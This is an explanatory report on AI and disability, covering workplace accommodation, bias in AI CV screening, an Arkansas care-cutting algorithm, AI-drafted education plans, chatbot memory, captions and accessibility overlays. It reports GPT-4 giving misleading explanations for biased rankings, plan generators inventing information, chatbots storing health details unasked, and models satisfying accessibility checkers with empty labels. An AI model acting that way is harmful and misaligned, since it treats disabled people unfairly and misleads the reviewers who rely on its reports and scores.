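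Jay would benefit from connecting Google's Gemini to email and stored files, because there is so much to sift through. But those files include information about students and research participants, and Google's settings would let Jay share only everything or nothing. Evan worries most about this kind of disclosure. Even a well-meaning colleague who uses AI to make a document accessible might reveal a teammate's disability to the company that runs the tool.

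They also differ on which tasks they would give to AI. Taylor uses it for calendars and reminders during episodes of chronic pain but refuses to write with it, because learning to write is part of becoming a researcher. Jay feels bad about letting a bot write to a person, but is angry enough about the time lost to inaccessible systems to consider it.

The group decided to ask about disclosure before anyone uses a shared AI account, and to agree with each researcher on core skills to learn without AI. The second rule will need care, because a blind researcher could write all the code for an analysis unaided and still need AI to describe the graph it produces. The lab could work this out partly because it is small and its members discuss accessibility all the time. A junior blind employee in a large company would have much less say.

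### Must an employer allow an AI tool?

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires most employers to make reasonable accommodations, which can include assistive technology. British employers have a similar duty. Neither duty gives a worker the right to a particular product, but an employer who rejects a request only because of a general ban on AI is taking a legal risk.

US employers are supposed to discuss an accommodation request with the employee. Georgia DOAS (2026), the state of Georgia's administrative services department, describes this as a flexible process of working out what the person needs and what would meet that need. The law firm Maynard Nexsen, in *Use of AI Tools as a Reasonable Accommodation?* (2026), advises employers to consider whether the tool would let the person do the essential parts of the job, what it would cost, and whether they can reduce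 any security and privacy risks. A tool that did those essential parts in the person's place would probably not meet the first criterion.

Angeliz Bruno Cedeno, a security host at Disney World, developed light sensitivity and astigmatism after giving birth, and her doctor prescribed Meta smart glasses. Disney refused her request to wear them because it banned smart glasses for all employees. She sued in October 2025, and also alleges that Disney retaliated when she complained, according to HCAMag's *Disney faces lawsuit over worker's prescription smart glasses accommodation*. Maynard Nexsen calls the case, *Cedeno v. Walt Disney World*, the first lawsuit on the subject. It was still at an early stage in March 2026.

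The law firm expects the decision to clarify when an AI tool counts as a reasonable accommodation, but a court could ask only whether ordinary tinted prescription lenses would have been enough and never consider the AI features. The case of a blind employee who needs a chatbot to read diagrams would raise the question much more directly.

Even when AI tools are approved, workers can't always use them. One worker in Shock and Silverman's survey, who is blind and has ADHD, had permission to use AI meeting summaries, but they worked only if the person running the meeting had the right account settings. Another could not use image descriptions for part of a job because the screens contained contact details that the employer forbade staff to upload.

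Many disabled workers never ask their employer for permission to use AI. Eight of the blind software professionals worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of them used it secretly, in some cases on a personal laptop. An official request would have drawn attention to their disability, and some had started using AI to avoid that attention. Bans meant to protect confidential data may therefore move some of it onto devices that employers cannot monitor. Employers would probably do better to approve a secure tool that anyone can use without giving a reason.

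## Where do AI systems treat disabled people worse than others?

Compared with the AI they use themselves, disabled people have much less control over software that others use to judge them, such as chatbots that sort job applications, and they often don't know it is being used. Researchers have found such systems marking down disabled job applicants, and a lawsuit in Arkansas exposed errors in software that cut disabled people's home care. In the largest hiring audit, though, the penalty for disability was much smaller than the one human employers impose.

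### How the bias gets in

Training data may include too little about disabled people. Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of ordinary text, then align it by training it on selected examples of good answers. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examined 110,295 safety examples used to align Olmo-3, a model whose training data are public. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.1% for race and 5.8% for gender. But examples that argued for the group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. In hiring tests on several families of models, alignment increased the advantage of women and Black candidates and the disadvantage of disabled candidates. These results are consistent with the shortage of such examples contributing to the penalty for disabled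 candidates, but nobody retrained a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrank.

Models also learn which words tend to appear together, so they can come to treat a word like "blind" as negative in itself. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) cites tests by Venkit and others that found explicit bias against disability in commercial services that score text for sentiment or toxicity. A website that relied on one of these services could hide a harmless post because its author mentioned being blind.

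More training data does not always make AI work better for people who differ from the average. In a 2018 essay, Jutta Treviranus, who directs a design research centre in Toronto, described testing self-driving car software on footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The software would have driven into her. After its developers trained it on more wheelchair users, it produced the same result with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchair users move forwards. This is one person's account of a demonstration, but the reasoning applies to any system that treats unusual cases as errors. Speech recognisers fail people with severe dysarthria for a similar reason.

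Software can also predict the wrong thing. Records seldom show how much help a person needs, so developers train systems to predict something they do show, such as spending. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined a US system that used predicted costs to pick patients for extra care. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the system gave them lower scores. The study was about race, but such a system would also underestimate the needs of a disabled person whose spending was low because they had gone without care.

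### Ranking job applicants

In the hypothetical vacancy described earlier, an applicant was ranked lower for listing an award from a disability charity. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They took the CV of a disabled graduate student in computer science and an advertisement for a research job at a large software company. They made six versions of the CV, each with four extra items connected to disability: a finalist's place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, compared each version with the original CV ten times.

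The enhanced CV had everything in the plain one and more, so it should have ranked first every time. GPT-4 ranked it first in 15 of 60 trials, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

| Disability mentioned in the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 (of 10) | Ranked first by customised GPT-4 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
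| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total (of 60) | 15 | 37 |

The customised version was the same model with written instructions about inclusion and disability justice, which anyone can add without programming. The instructions greatly improved the result for the deaf candidate but did not improve it for the candidate with depression.

GPT-4 also generated reasons for its rankings. It described the autistic candidate's CV as placing less emphasis on leadership, although that CV listed an extra leadership award, and described disability advocacy as a "slight deviation" from technical work. These explanations are also generated text and may not reveal what caused the rankings. They could still persuade a recruiter. Glazko and colleagues cite research in which even experienced, sceptical recruiters sometimes deferred to a system's advice.

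This was a small experiment with one CV, one job and a model that is now obsolete. GPT-4 was also erratic, failing to declare a tie in three of ten comparisons between identical CVs. But the researchers found that extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a candidate's rank, so the CV's added length is not a good explanation for the result.

#### Later audits

Wang and colleagues ran a far larger test on 29 models, the newest of them from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model made 70,800 choices between two invented candidates, for jobs in 177 US occupations. Every CV stated the candidate's gender and race and whether they reported a disability. The researchers then estimated how much weight each fact carried:

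log (chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

For the 20 aligned models, the weight on disability was −0.066, which means a disability lowered a candidate's odds of winning by about 6% (e^−0.066 ≈ 0.94). In 1,000 contests between otherwise equal candidates, the disabled candidate would win about 483 instead of 500. Having half a year less education lowered the odds by about the same amount.

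The penalty was larger for candidates with no work experience, whose odds fell by about 11%. Many disabled people have gaps in their work history, often because employers have turned them down.

Human employers treat disabled applicants worse than the models do. Wang and colleagues compare their result with a review of experiments in which researchers sent invented applications to real employers, and disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses. One such experiment in the United States found a gap of 26%. The comparison is rough, because the employers were deciding whether to reply to an application, while the models had to pick one of two. But the difference between employers and models is so large that the methods alone are unlikely to explain it. Disabled applicants may still not gain when a company adopts the software, because the people who interview the shortlist may add their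 own prejudice to the model's.

Wang and colleagues also worry that if every model shared a bias, an applicant would face it at one employer after another. This concern is weaker for disability than for gender, because every aligned model favoured women, while some favoured disabled candidates and others rated them lower.

Models have probably improved, but the two studies can't show by how much because they disclosed disability differently. Disabled candidates lost three contests in four in the 2024 study, where the CV listed an award from a disability organisation, and slightly more than half in the later study, where a line on a form declared the disability. An award invites irrelevant guesses about a candidate's interests that a line on a form does not, and applicants are more likely to list an award than to declare a disability on a CV. Measuring the improvement would require repeating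 the 2024 experiment on current models. Until then, applicants can avoid the risk by leaving the award out, as some of the 2024 researchers had themselves been told to do, but this weakens their CV.

Audits can also examine how models describe candidates. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models generate 2,820 hiring scenarios and looked for harms such as tokenism and treating disabled people as inspirational. These harms rose sharply when a disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste. Wang and colleagues found no significant extra penalty for disabled women or disabled Black candidates, so a model can apparently choose between people fairly evenly while describing some of them in demeaning ways.

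Developers can reduce bias when they look for it. Glazko and colleagues describe research on a commercial hiring assessment with data on 400,000 people. The research compared candidates who used settings for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who did not, and found that the developers' corrections for bias worked.

#### The Intuit complaint and the law

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners filed a complaint with state and federal regulators against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue, which supplies video interviews. They acted for D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for promotion. According to the complaint, she had to take an automated video interview, asked for human captioning and did not get it. Intuit turned her down for the promotion, and her feedback included advice to practise "active listening".

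Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI scoring in the interview. If HireVue is right, the dispute is mainly about a refused accommodation. If software did score her answers, it may also have marked her down for speaking differently from hearing candidates.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not use a test that tends to screen out disabled people unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. An applicant does not have to show hostility. Finding out that software made the decision, and how, is harder. Derek Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, is trying to do this in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that a software company can be liable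 as an agent of the employers who use its software, and in 2025 she allowed other older applicants to join the age claim.

Newer laws deal with automated decisions directly. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, software that measures things like reaction time may discriminate against disabled applicants, and an employer may have to offer an accommodation. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software and systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias, but only by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant who mentioned autism could still pass.

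Adding disability to such audits would be difficult. Many applicants do not disclose a disability, and the 2024 results for blindness and autism differed so much that a single average for "disabled" would have hidden the worst results. Testing the software with invented CVs, as the researchers did, avoids both problems.

### An algorithm that cut care at home

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person on Medicaid would receive. The state then switched to an algorithm, arguing that nurses were inconsistent. A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but software used the answers to assign each person to a group with a fixed number of hours. The nurse could not override the result.

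Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and relied on an aide to get out of bed and to eat, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. A new system that sorted people into categories gave her 32, although her condition had not improved, as Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). The categories, called Resource Utilization Groups, were designed to predict how much care people with similar characteristics use. Someone whose needs were unusual for their group could lose hours even if the software worked perfectly.

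Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of a group of clients, and the case exposed mistakes in the software that none of them could have found alone. The vendor had used a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes. A separate error in coding cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours of care.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the clients who had sued. In 2018 the trial judge barred the formula because the state had adopted it without proper public notice, and Arkansas later moved to a different assessment. The clients won on procedure, so the courts did not have to decide whether the formula was fair. An equally crude formula would be harder to stop if a state gave proper notice. But public notice at least lets disabled people and their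 lawyers look for errors before anyone loses care.

### Education plans drafted with AI

In American schools, every pupil in special education must have an individualized education program (IEP), a legally binding plan of goals and services. Other disabled pupils may have a "504 plan", which lists accommodations. In *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed 275 licensed special education teachers for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation. In the 2024–25 school year, 57% used AI to help with these plans, up from 39% the year before. Some of the rise may be due to a change in the survey question, which covered generative AI in the first year and AI in general in the second.

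Between 28% and 31% of the teachers used AI for each of three tasks: finding trends in a pupil's progress, summarising plans and choosing accommodations. Another 21% had it write only the narrative portion, and 15%, or about 41 teachers, had it write a plan in full, up from 8%. The published results do not show how many relied on AI alone, because a teacher can check and rewrite a plan that AI wrote, but the share is probably below 15%. NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026) describes the whole 15% as relying entirely on AI.

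#### Can a generated plan be individual?

Federal law requires a disabled child's education plan to fit that particular child. A plan that AI produces from a few details, without substantial review by a teacher, probably fails this requirement, according to a CDT paper summarised by K-12 Dive. Ariana Aboulafia, who wrote the paper, told NPR that models built on recognising patterns are "to a certain extent, inherently incompatible" with tailoring a plan to one child.

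Tests of two commercial plan generators, MagicSchool and Playground IEP, support the concern. Foo Law Lab's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025) reports that Georgetown University students entered identical descriptions many times and never got the same plan twice. When the descriptions of two autistic pupils differed only in gender, MagicSchool listed technology and science as strengths for the boy but not for the girl. It also attributed sensory problems to autistic pupils whose descriptions mentioned none. Playground sometimes made up missing information.

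The plans differed in substance, not just wording. One description of a Jewish boy or girl with ADHD led to a quiet space for prayer in one plan and a monthly cultural discussion group in another. Yet nearly all the plans set the same target of 80% success for the pupil. Foo Law Lab points out that teachers who write plans by hand also overuse that figure. In Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs*, Perry Zirkel, a specialist in special education law, similarly says that AI has many of the same advantages and drawbacks as the plan-writing software schools already use.

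Teachers who use chatbots carefully can make a strong case for them. Mary Acebu, a middle school teacher in California, used to spend about 45 minutes writing three or four goals for one pupil, much of it searching a binder of state standards. She now uses chatbots that she set up with those standards, checks everything they produce and spends the time she saves with pupils. One boy could not read at the start of seventh grade and now reads confidently. Acebu credits the extra teaching time, though it is impossible to tell the cause from one pupil's progress. She also has a doctorate in instructional technology, so her results may not be typical.

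NPR reports studies from the universities of Virginia and Central Florida in which teachers who used AI appropriately wrote plans as good as or better than those they wrote alone. A literature review in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026) suggests that the gains may go mostly to less experienced teachers, since experienced ones often write equally good goals with or without AI. In the CDT survey, 64% of parents of children with a plan and 63% of pupils with one thought this use of AI was a good idea, but those pupils were also more likely than their classmates to worry that an AI tool would treat them unfairly.

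A plan should therefore depend on what the teacher knows about the child, and AI can help put that knowledge into the required form. Foo Law Lab suggests designing the generators to produce bullet points instead of finished prose, so that a qualified person has to think about each one. Teachers would save less time this way, but they should probably be spending that time on the plan anyway.

Courts have not settled the legal question. According to Zirkel's column in the same journal, AI first appeared in special education litigation in a Utah ruling of May 2026. The parents' side had cited court cases that AI had invented, and the judge ordered their lawyer to pay the school district $7,000. The ruling did not involve an AI-written plan.

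Privacy is a more immediate problem. A plan contains a child's diagnosis, test results and school history, and some teachers paste these into free chatbots. Education Week (2025) notes that entering test results into an unsecured platform can break student privacy law. Using a school-approved product lowers this risk, but its supplier can still have a data breach.

### Stereotypes in text and images

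Chatbots' advice on accessibility covers some disabilities much better than others. Dash and colleagues asked 17 models 35 questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible, and counted how many of nine kinds of disability each answer addressed. The models' average coverage ranged from 44% to 64%. Most models regularly mentioned vision, hearing and mobility but rarely speech. The test was somewhat harsh, since it limited answers to a few hundred words and a useful answer need not mention every kind of disability. GPT-4.1, which scored highest, had also drafted the questions and helped to grade the answers. Still, a company that asked one of these models for a checklist could end up with a ramp and captions but nothing for a customer who cannot speak clearly.

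Models are also poor at recognising ableist speech. In one study that Dash and colleagues summarise, models and toxicity filters rated 100 ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did. In another, models screening for hostility towards autistic people relied on keywords and missed the context. Such a filter can block an autistic person who discusses an insult but allow a polite message that says autistic people should not have children.

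Improvement in image generators is hard to measure. Tian and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion XL with DALL·E 3, whose developer had done much more to prevent harmful stereotypes. Automatic analysis classed the overall mood as negative in 99% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, and in 88% of DALL·E 3's. But when three human judges compared pairs of these pictures, they chose DALL·E 3's as more negative in 66 of 93 comparisons, perhaps because its scenes were richer and more emotional.

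DALL·E 3 also appeared to depict mental and physical disabilities more equally than Stable Diffusion did, mostly because it showed people with physical disabilities more negatively. For people who were blind, deaf or had impaired mobility, the share of pictures with a negative mood was 34% in Stable Diffusion and 63% in DALL·E 3. Both generators date from 2023, so current ones may do better or worse.

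### What chatbots remember about a disability

Disabled people often have to mention their disability to get a useful answer from a chatbot, and many chatbots now carry that information into later conversations. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about this. Most had used chatbots for more than a year, and several worked in technology.

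Participants usually disclosed a need instead of a diagnosis. One blind participant told chatbots only about using a screen reader and wanting fewer asterisks. A wheelchair user asked for accessible outings but never named their condition. Some found it easier to tell AI than to tell people. One was happier telling AI than taxi drivers, who had cancelled rides after learning that the passenger was blind.

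Seven participants welcomed the chatbot's memory because they did not have to explain themselves again, which improves access for people who type slowly. But the chatbot also brought up remembered details when they were not relevant. After one participant mentioned that caregivers prepared things in the morning, it ended every reminder to drink water with advice to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. It also stored details about the wrong person. When another participant researched a question for a client, the chatbot recorded the client's details as the participant's.

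Five participants said chatbots also gave them advice that ignored a physical limit they had stated. One with muscular dystrophy told a chatbot about feeling unwell, and it suggested getting up for a walk. A chatbot warned another, who cannot stand, not to stand up too quickly. These mistakes were mostly annoying, but a writing assistant made the insulting suggestion of changing an author "with" multiple sclerosis to an author "despite having" it.

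People may not know what a chatbot has stored about them. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and it had stored health information for 35% of the users. One participant in the interviews did not know until then that chatbots could remember anything.

Some participants worried more about the company holding their data than about the chatbot. One had mentioned their disability in a chatbot's settings, later applied for an internship at the company behind a chatbot they used, and was quickly rejected. They wondered whether the company had read their history. Nothing suggests that it had, but an applicant has no way to check. In a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, also cited by Taheri and colleagues, 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human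 one for sensitive documents if it neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

Eight participants discussed a button on each message for choosing what the chatbot should remember, and four of them did not want it. One of the four explained that people can't know in advance when a fact will become relevant. Several preferred to see what the chatbot had stored, delete parts of it, or keep work and personal conversations apart. One, who had worked in software for 15 years, already kept conversations apart manually by using separate accounts, which takes time and technical confidence that many disabled users do not have.

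## Does AI replace human help and accessible design?

Whether AI improves or worsens support for disabled people depends largely on what an institution would have provided without it. Automatic captions may be worse for a deaf student whose university used to pay a good captioner, but they are a large improvement for one whose university provided no captions.

### Who keeps the saving?

A university that replaces its captioners with software saves money, but its deaf students have to spot the software's errors without being able to hear the lecture. Because captions still appear on the screen, the university may never notice that they got worse, and so has little reason to switch back.

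Image descriptions raise the same problem. The University of York's *AI and Accessibility* (2025) points out that a good description depends on why the author chose the picture, for example as a typical case or as an exception. Software given only the picture lacks this information. An author who publishes its description unchecked gives "the illusion of inclusivity", because the page appears accessible.

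Defenders of AI answer that most content never had a human captioner or describer to replace, and that nobody was going to pay for captions on most lecture recordings and podcasts. Some critics accept this. In *"AI is inevitable" is bullshit*, Eric Eggert attacks his fellow web accessibility specialists' enthusiasm for AI, but he often uses it to generate captions for videos that would otherwise have none. He considers these captions too poor to publish.

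Automatic captions are much cheaper than captions made by people. In 2024 the American company Rev charged about $2 a minute for human captions and $0.25 a minute for automatic ones, while OpenAI charged software developers $0.006 a minute for transcription by Whisper. An hour's lecture therefore cost about $120 with human captions, $15 with Rev's automatic captions and $0.36 with Whisper. Live captioning by a person often costs more.

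Suppose a university has 1,000 hours of recorded lectures and $12,000 to spend. The table compares three plans, using Rev's price for human work and OpenAI's price for automatic work.

| Plan | Human captions | Automatic captions only | No captions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 hours | 0 | 900 hours | $12,000 |
| Software only | 0 | 1,000 hours | 0 | $360 |
| Software for everything, people with the rest | 97 hours | 903 hours | 0 | $12,000 |

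Critics fear the second plan, which saves $11,640 but takes human captions away from the students who had them. The third costs the same as the first and gives up only three hours of human captioning. Automatic captions use so little of the budget that a university that drops its human captioners has chosen to cut spending. These figures leave out staff time, and an hour spent correcting each transcript would cost far more than 36 cents.

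The substitution argument also depends on the human service being better, which it sometimes isn't. Viewers in the Gallaudet study preferred prompt automatic captions to broadcast captions that arrived many seconds late. Students who still need a person, perhaps for a noisy seminar, have the most to lose when they are told that the course "already has captions". American public universities must normally give primary consideration to the kind of help a disabled person asks for, but they may offer something else that works equally well, so a student may have to prove that the automatic captions don't work as well.

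### Overlays and the accessiBe case

An accessibility overlay is a script that is supposed to repair a website automatically. The site's owner adds a line of code that makes each visitor's browser fetch the script when a page opens. The script looks for problems such as unlabelled buttons, guesses the missing labels and changes that visitor's copy of the page. Many overlays also add a menu for adjusting text size and colours. Hudson Cook's *FTC Targets Accessibility Overlays* explains that these changes are temporary. The site's own code stays the same, so the barriers return if the owner stops paying.

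The best-known supplier is accessiBe. According to the law firm Fredrikson, accessiBe advertised that its overlay, accessWidget, could make any business's site comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international technical rules for accessible websites, within 48 hours for $490 a year. The company said one line of code would immediately meet 30% of the requirements, and AI would then handle the other 70%.

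In a January 2025 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, alleged that accessWidget often failed on basic parts of a page, such as menus, headings, tables and images. Hinckley Allen, another law firm, lists some of the complaint's examples: one product photo had the description "img_4534 scaled", some search boxes trapped people who navigate by keyboard, and some shops did not tell screen-reader users that an item had gone into the basket. accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they checked by hand, according to a passage of the complaint quoted in Silktide's *FTC proposes $1 million fine against accessiBe over misleading AI accessibility claims*. The FTC also accused the company of disguising advertisements as independent reviews.

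accessiBe settled, and in April 2025 the FTC approved a final order. The company must pay $1 million, and it may not say that its automated products can make any website meet WCAG unless it has evidence. accessiBe denies the allegations and says that the complaint did not challenge its technology's ability to make sites comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act. No court tested either side's account. The order restricts what accessiBe can claim but leaves it free to sell the product.

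Adrian Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, thinks the penalty is too small to change anyone's behaviour. By his figures, it was about 2% of accessiBe's 2024 revenue, and competitors could treat such a sum as a cost of doing business. He may be underrating the order itself, since the FTC says each later violation could cost accessiBe up to $51,744, but that threat applies only to accessiBe. Its customers were worse off than the company because they had paid for protection and, as Fredrikson notes, scores of them were sued anyway.

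### Has AI made the web more accessible?

Each February the American organisation WebAIM runs an automatic accessibility checker on the home pages of the million most popular websites. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) concludes from the latest results that the web is less accessible than it was a year earlier. The table combines figures from WebAIM (2025) with those reported in Lancaster and Cutmore's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026). An element is any component of a page, such as a heading, a link or an image.

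| Average home page | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected errors | 56.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Share of pages with a detected WCAG failure | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Elements | 1,173 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per 100 elements | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Six basic faults, including faint text and missing image descriptions, make up 96% of the errors. A page fails if a checker finds even one violation. Checkers cannot find every violation, so the true failure rate is higher.

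WebAIM partly blames "automated or AI-assisted coding practices" for worsening web accessibility, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026). The evidence for this is thin. WebAIM's checker cannot tell which pages AI wrote, and the 2026 results are almost the same as those for 2024, when developers relied on AI much less. In *This, Still Not for Everyone*, Ott (2026) suspects that the small change in the share of failing pages is ordinary variation. Errors have also become rarer relative to page size, but screen reader users encounter more of them on each page, and WebAIM warns that extra layout elements can make this ratio look better than it should.

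The survey shows that AI has not yet made the web much more accessible. Models that can describe a photograph have been cheap and widely available since 2023, but 53.1% of home pages still had an image with no description in 2026, down from 55.5% the year before.

#### What coding tools produce

Developers increasingly have AI write entire web pages. The AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC), which the GAAD Foundation and the software company ServiceNow launched in 2025, tests how accessible such pages are when the request doesn't mention accessibility. According to ServiceNow, it asks models for web pages and runs an automatic checker over the code. In AIMAC's comparison of 37 models, GPT-5.2 Pro did best, with 4 critical violations against an average of 16.

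AI-written pages may already be more accessible than most existing ones. The models averaged 9.4 violations on the test's government pages, while real government home pages averaged 37.2 errors in WebAIM's 2025 survey. The two figures come from different checkers, according to AIMAC's *Government* page. The comparison also favors the models because real sites carry advertising, tracking code and years of additions that a newly generated page lacks.

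Automatic checkers have a more serious weakness. They can confirm that an image has a description but not that the description is useful. A picture labelled "image" passes, even though a screen reader will just read out "image". In *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) had three models generate 300 pages and reported 541 labels of this kind, most often vague buttons and links such as "Read more". Claude Sonnet 4 produced 0.3 per page, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.5 and GPT-4o 1.8.

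Those counts are rough. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to twice the stated total, and the counts rely on the models' own judgments. When four human experts assessed a sample, they agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance. One person may find a "Submit" button vague, while another finds it clear enough if the page has only one form. The models are also old now, but the problem will persist in newer ones if developers train them to satisfy automatic checkers, because a model can get a perfect score with empty labels.

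AI can catch some of these mistakes too. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes a GPT-4o tool that checked 45 images for bad descriptions. It was right about 28 of the 29 it failed but only 11 of the 15 it passed. A publisher could use such a tool to find bad descriptions, but has less reason to trust its approvals. Testing with disabled people remains the better check. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) includes such testing for newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and compares the problems blind testers found with the results of an automated check.

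### What the law asks of publishers

In April 2024 the US Department of Justice issued a rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act requiring state and local public bodies to make their websites and apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, the middle of three levels. According to Campus Technology's *DOJ Extends Deadline for ADA Title II Compliance* (2026), the rule covers public schools and universities, including their student portals and course-material systems. If the blind student with the undescribed chart attends an American state university, the rule will generally apply to the reading that contains the chart.

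The student will have to wait longer for it. Four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) delayed both compliance dates by a year. Bodies serving 50,000 people or more now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones until 26 April 2028. The general duty not to discriminate still applies, so the student can request an accessible copy, but the Department concedes that people may have to wait for one.

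AI was one of the reasons for the delay. In 2024 the Department had partly justified its deadlines by citing the growing range of technology for making content accessible. In 2026 it said that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". It added that public bodies were using AI to produce new content that might be inaccessible. Universities had complained about the cost, and one member of Congress said that scientific material still needed human oversight.

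The National Federation of the Blind had opposed any delay, arguing that the rule followed 14 years of consideration and already reflected a compromise. Public bodies can also claim an undue burden when a particular change would cost too much. The Department replied that preparing such defences takes time and money away from repairs. Its concern about small towns with few staff is reasonable. But it also wrote that "technology still needs time to advance", which is a version of the worst case of the substitution argument, where disabled people go without accessible pages now because software may make those pages cheaper to produce later.

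Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has applied to private businesses that sell certain products and services in the European Union, including online shops, consumer banking, phones and e-books. Very small service companies are exempt, and others can argue that complying would be a disproportionate burden. Each EU country sets its own penalties. A company that sells the student's statistics textbook as an e-book in the EU could therefore have a duty to describe the chart, wherever it is based.

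AI output can satisfy both laws if it is good enough, because their requirements apply to the result, regardless of who or what produced it. WCAG requires a description that serves the same purpose as the image. The description "line chart" would pass an automatic checker but fail that requirement. An AI-written account of the trend, with a correct table of the numbers, could meet it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes WCAG, advises that automatic captions do not meet the requirements unless someone has confirmed that they are accurate. AI can therefore do much of the drafting, but an institution that publishes the draft without reading it is taking a legal risk.

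### Why accessibility specialists disagree

Karl Groves argues in *AI is the future of accessibility* that the sceptics in his profession are holding it back. He points to live captions, image-description apps and software that recognises unusual speech, and says that people who judge AI by its current faults overlook how fast it is improving. He hopes for screen readers that can identify what an unlabelled button does, so that anyone can use a badly built site. He says many of the advances he hopes for are already here, though he would not yet use AI to write complex software.

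Eggert expects AI to make people settle for "good enough". He has seen shops whose automatic descriptions of the same garment differ from one photo to the next, and when others praised AI descriptions, he almost always found something important missing. He also worries that if AI replaces junior staff, nobody will gain the experience needed to review its output. He would spend the effort on training people to build accessible sites from the start.

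Much of this disagreement is about who uses the tool. Most of Groves's examples are tools that disabled people choose for themselves, while Eggert and Roselli mainly object to tools that website owners adopt instead of doing accessibility work. The two arguments are compatible, and Aaron Gustafson, an accessibility strategist at Microsoft, comes close to accepting both in *Opportunities for AI in Accessibility*, published in A List Apart. He wants AI to draft image descriptions, even bad ones, for a person to correct. He also imagines software that converts a chart into a more accessible format, such as a spreadsheet.

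If a publisher is willing to act, it is better for a sighted employee there to correct a description, because one correction serves every reader. Groves's screen reader would still be useful for the millions of old pages that nobody will ever repair.

Eggert calls the enthusiasm for automatic fixes "technoableism in its clearest form" because it reduces access to a fault that "a magic script can make go away". The charge fits accessiBe's advertising well, since the company promised businesses they could buy access for disabled customers and not have to think about them again. It is much less convincing against a publisher who corrects an AI draft, or a deaf viewer who uses automatic captions because there are no others.

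### Accessibility inside an AI company

Better tools depend partly on the companies that build them. In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at one large technology company. The researchers do not name the company, but they worked there, and most list Google as their employer. The participants volunteered and may have cared more about accessibility than their colleagues, so the interviews cannot show how common the problems they reported are.

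Reorganisations and layoffs had scattered the company's accessibility experts. One manager found an expert who could help her team, then lost the contact in a round of cuts. Another participant remembered a central team that held office hours before templates and self-service replaced it. Teams were also launching products quickly. One voice product lacked captions, a basic requirement, because nobody was responsible for remembering them, and the omission caused a panic.

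Safety reviews did not fill the gap. The company had one set of rules for accessibility, written mainly for ordinary screens and buttons, and another for "responsible AI", which covers harms such as bias. A model that produces demeaning pictures of disabled people might not be covered by either. A safety analyst said reviewers tested for gender, race and religion "but we never focused on disability". The two sets of rules could also conflict. A filter for sexual content would have stopped an app from describing to blind users pictures that sighted users could view.

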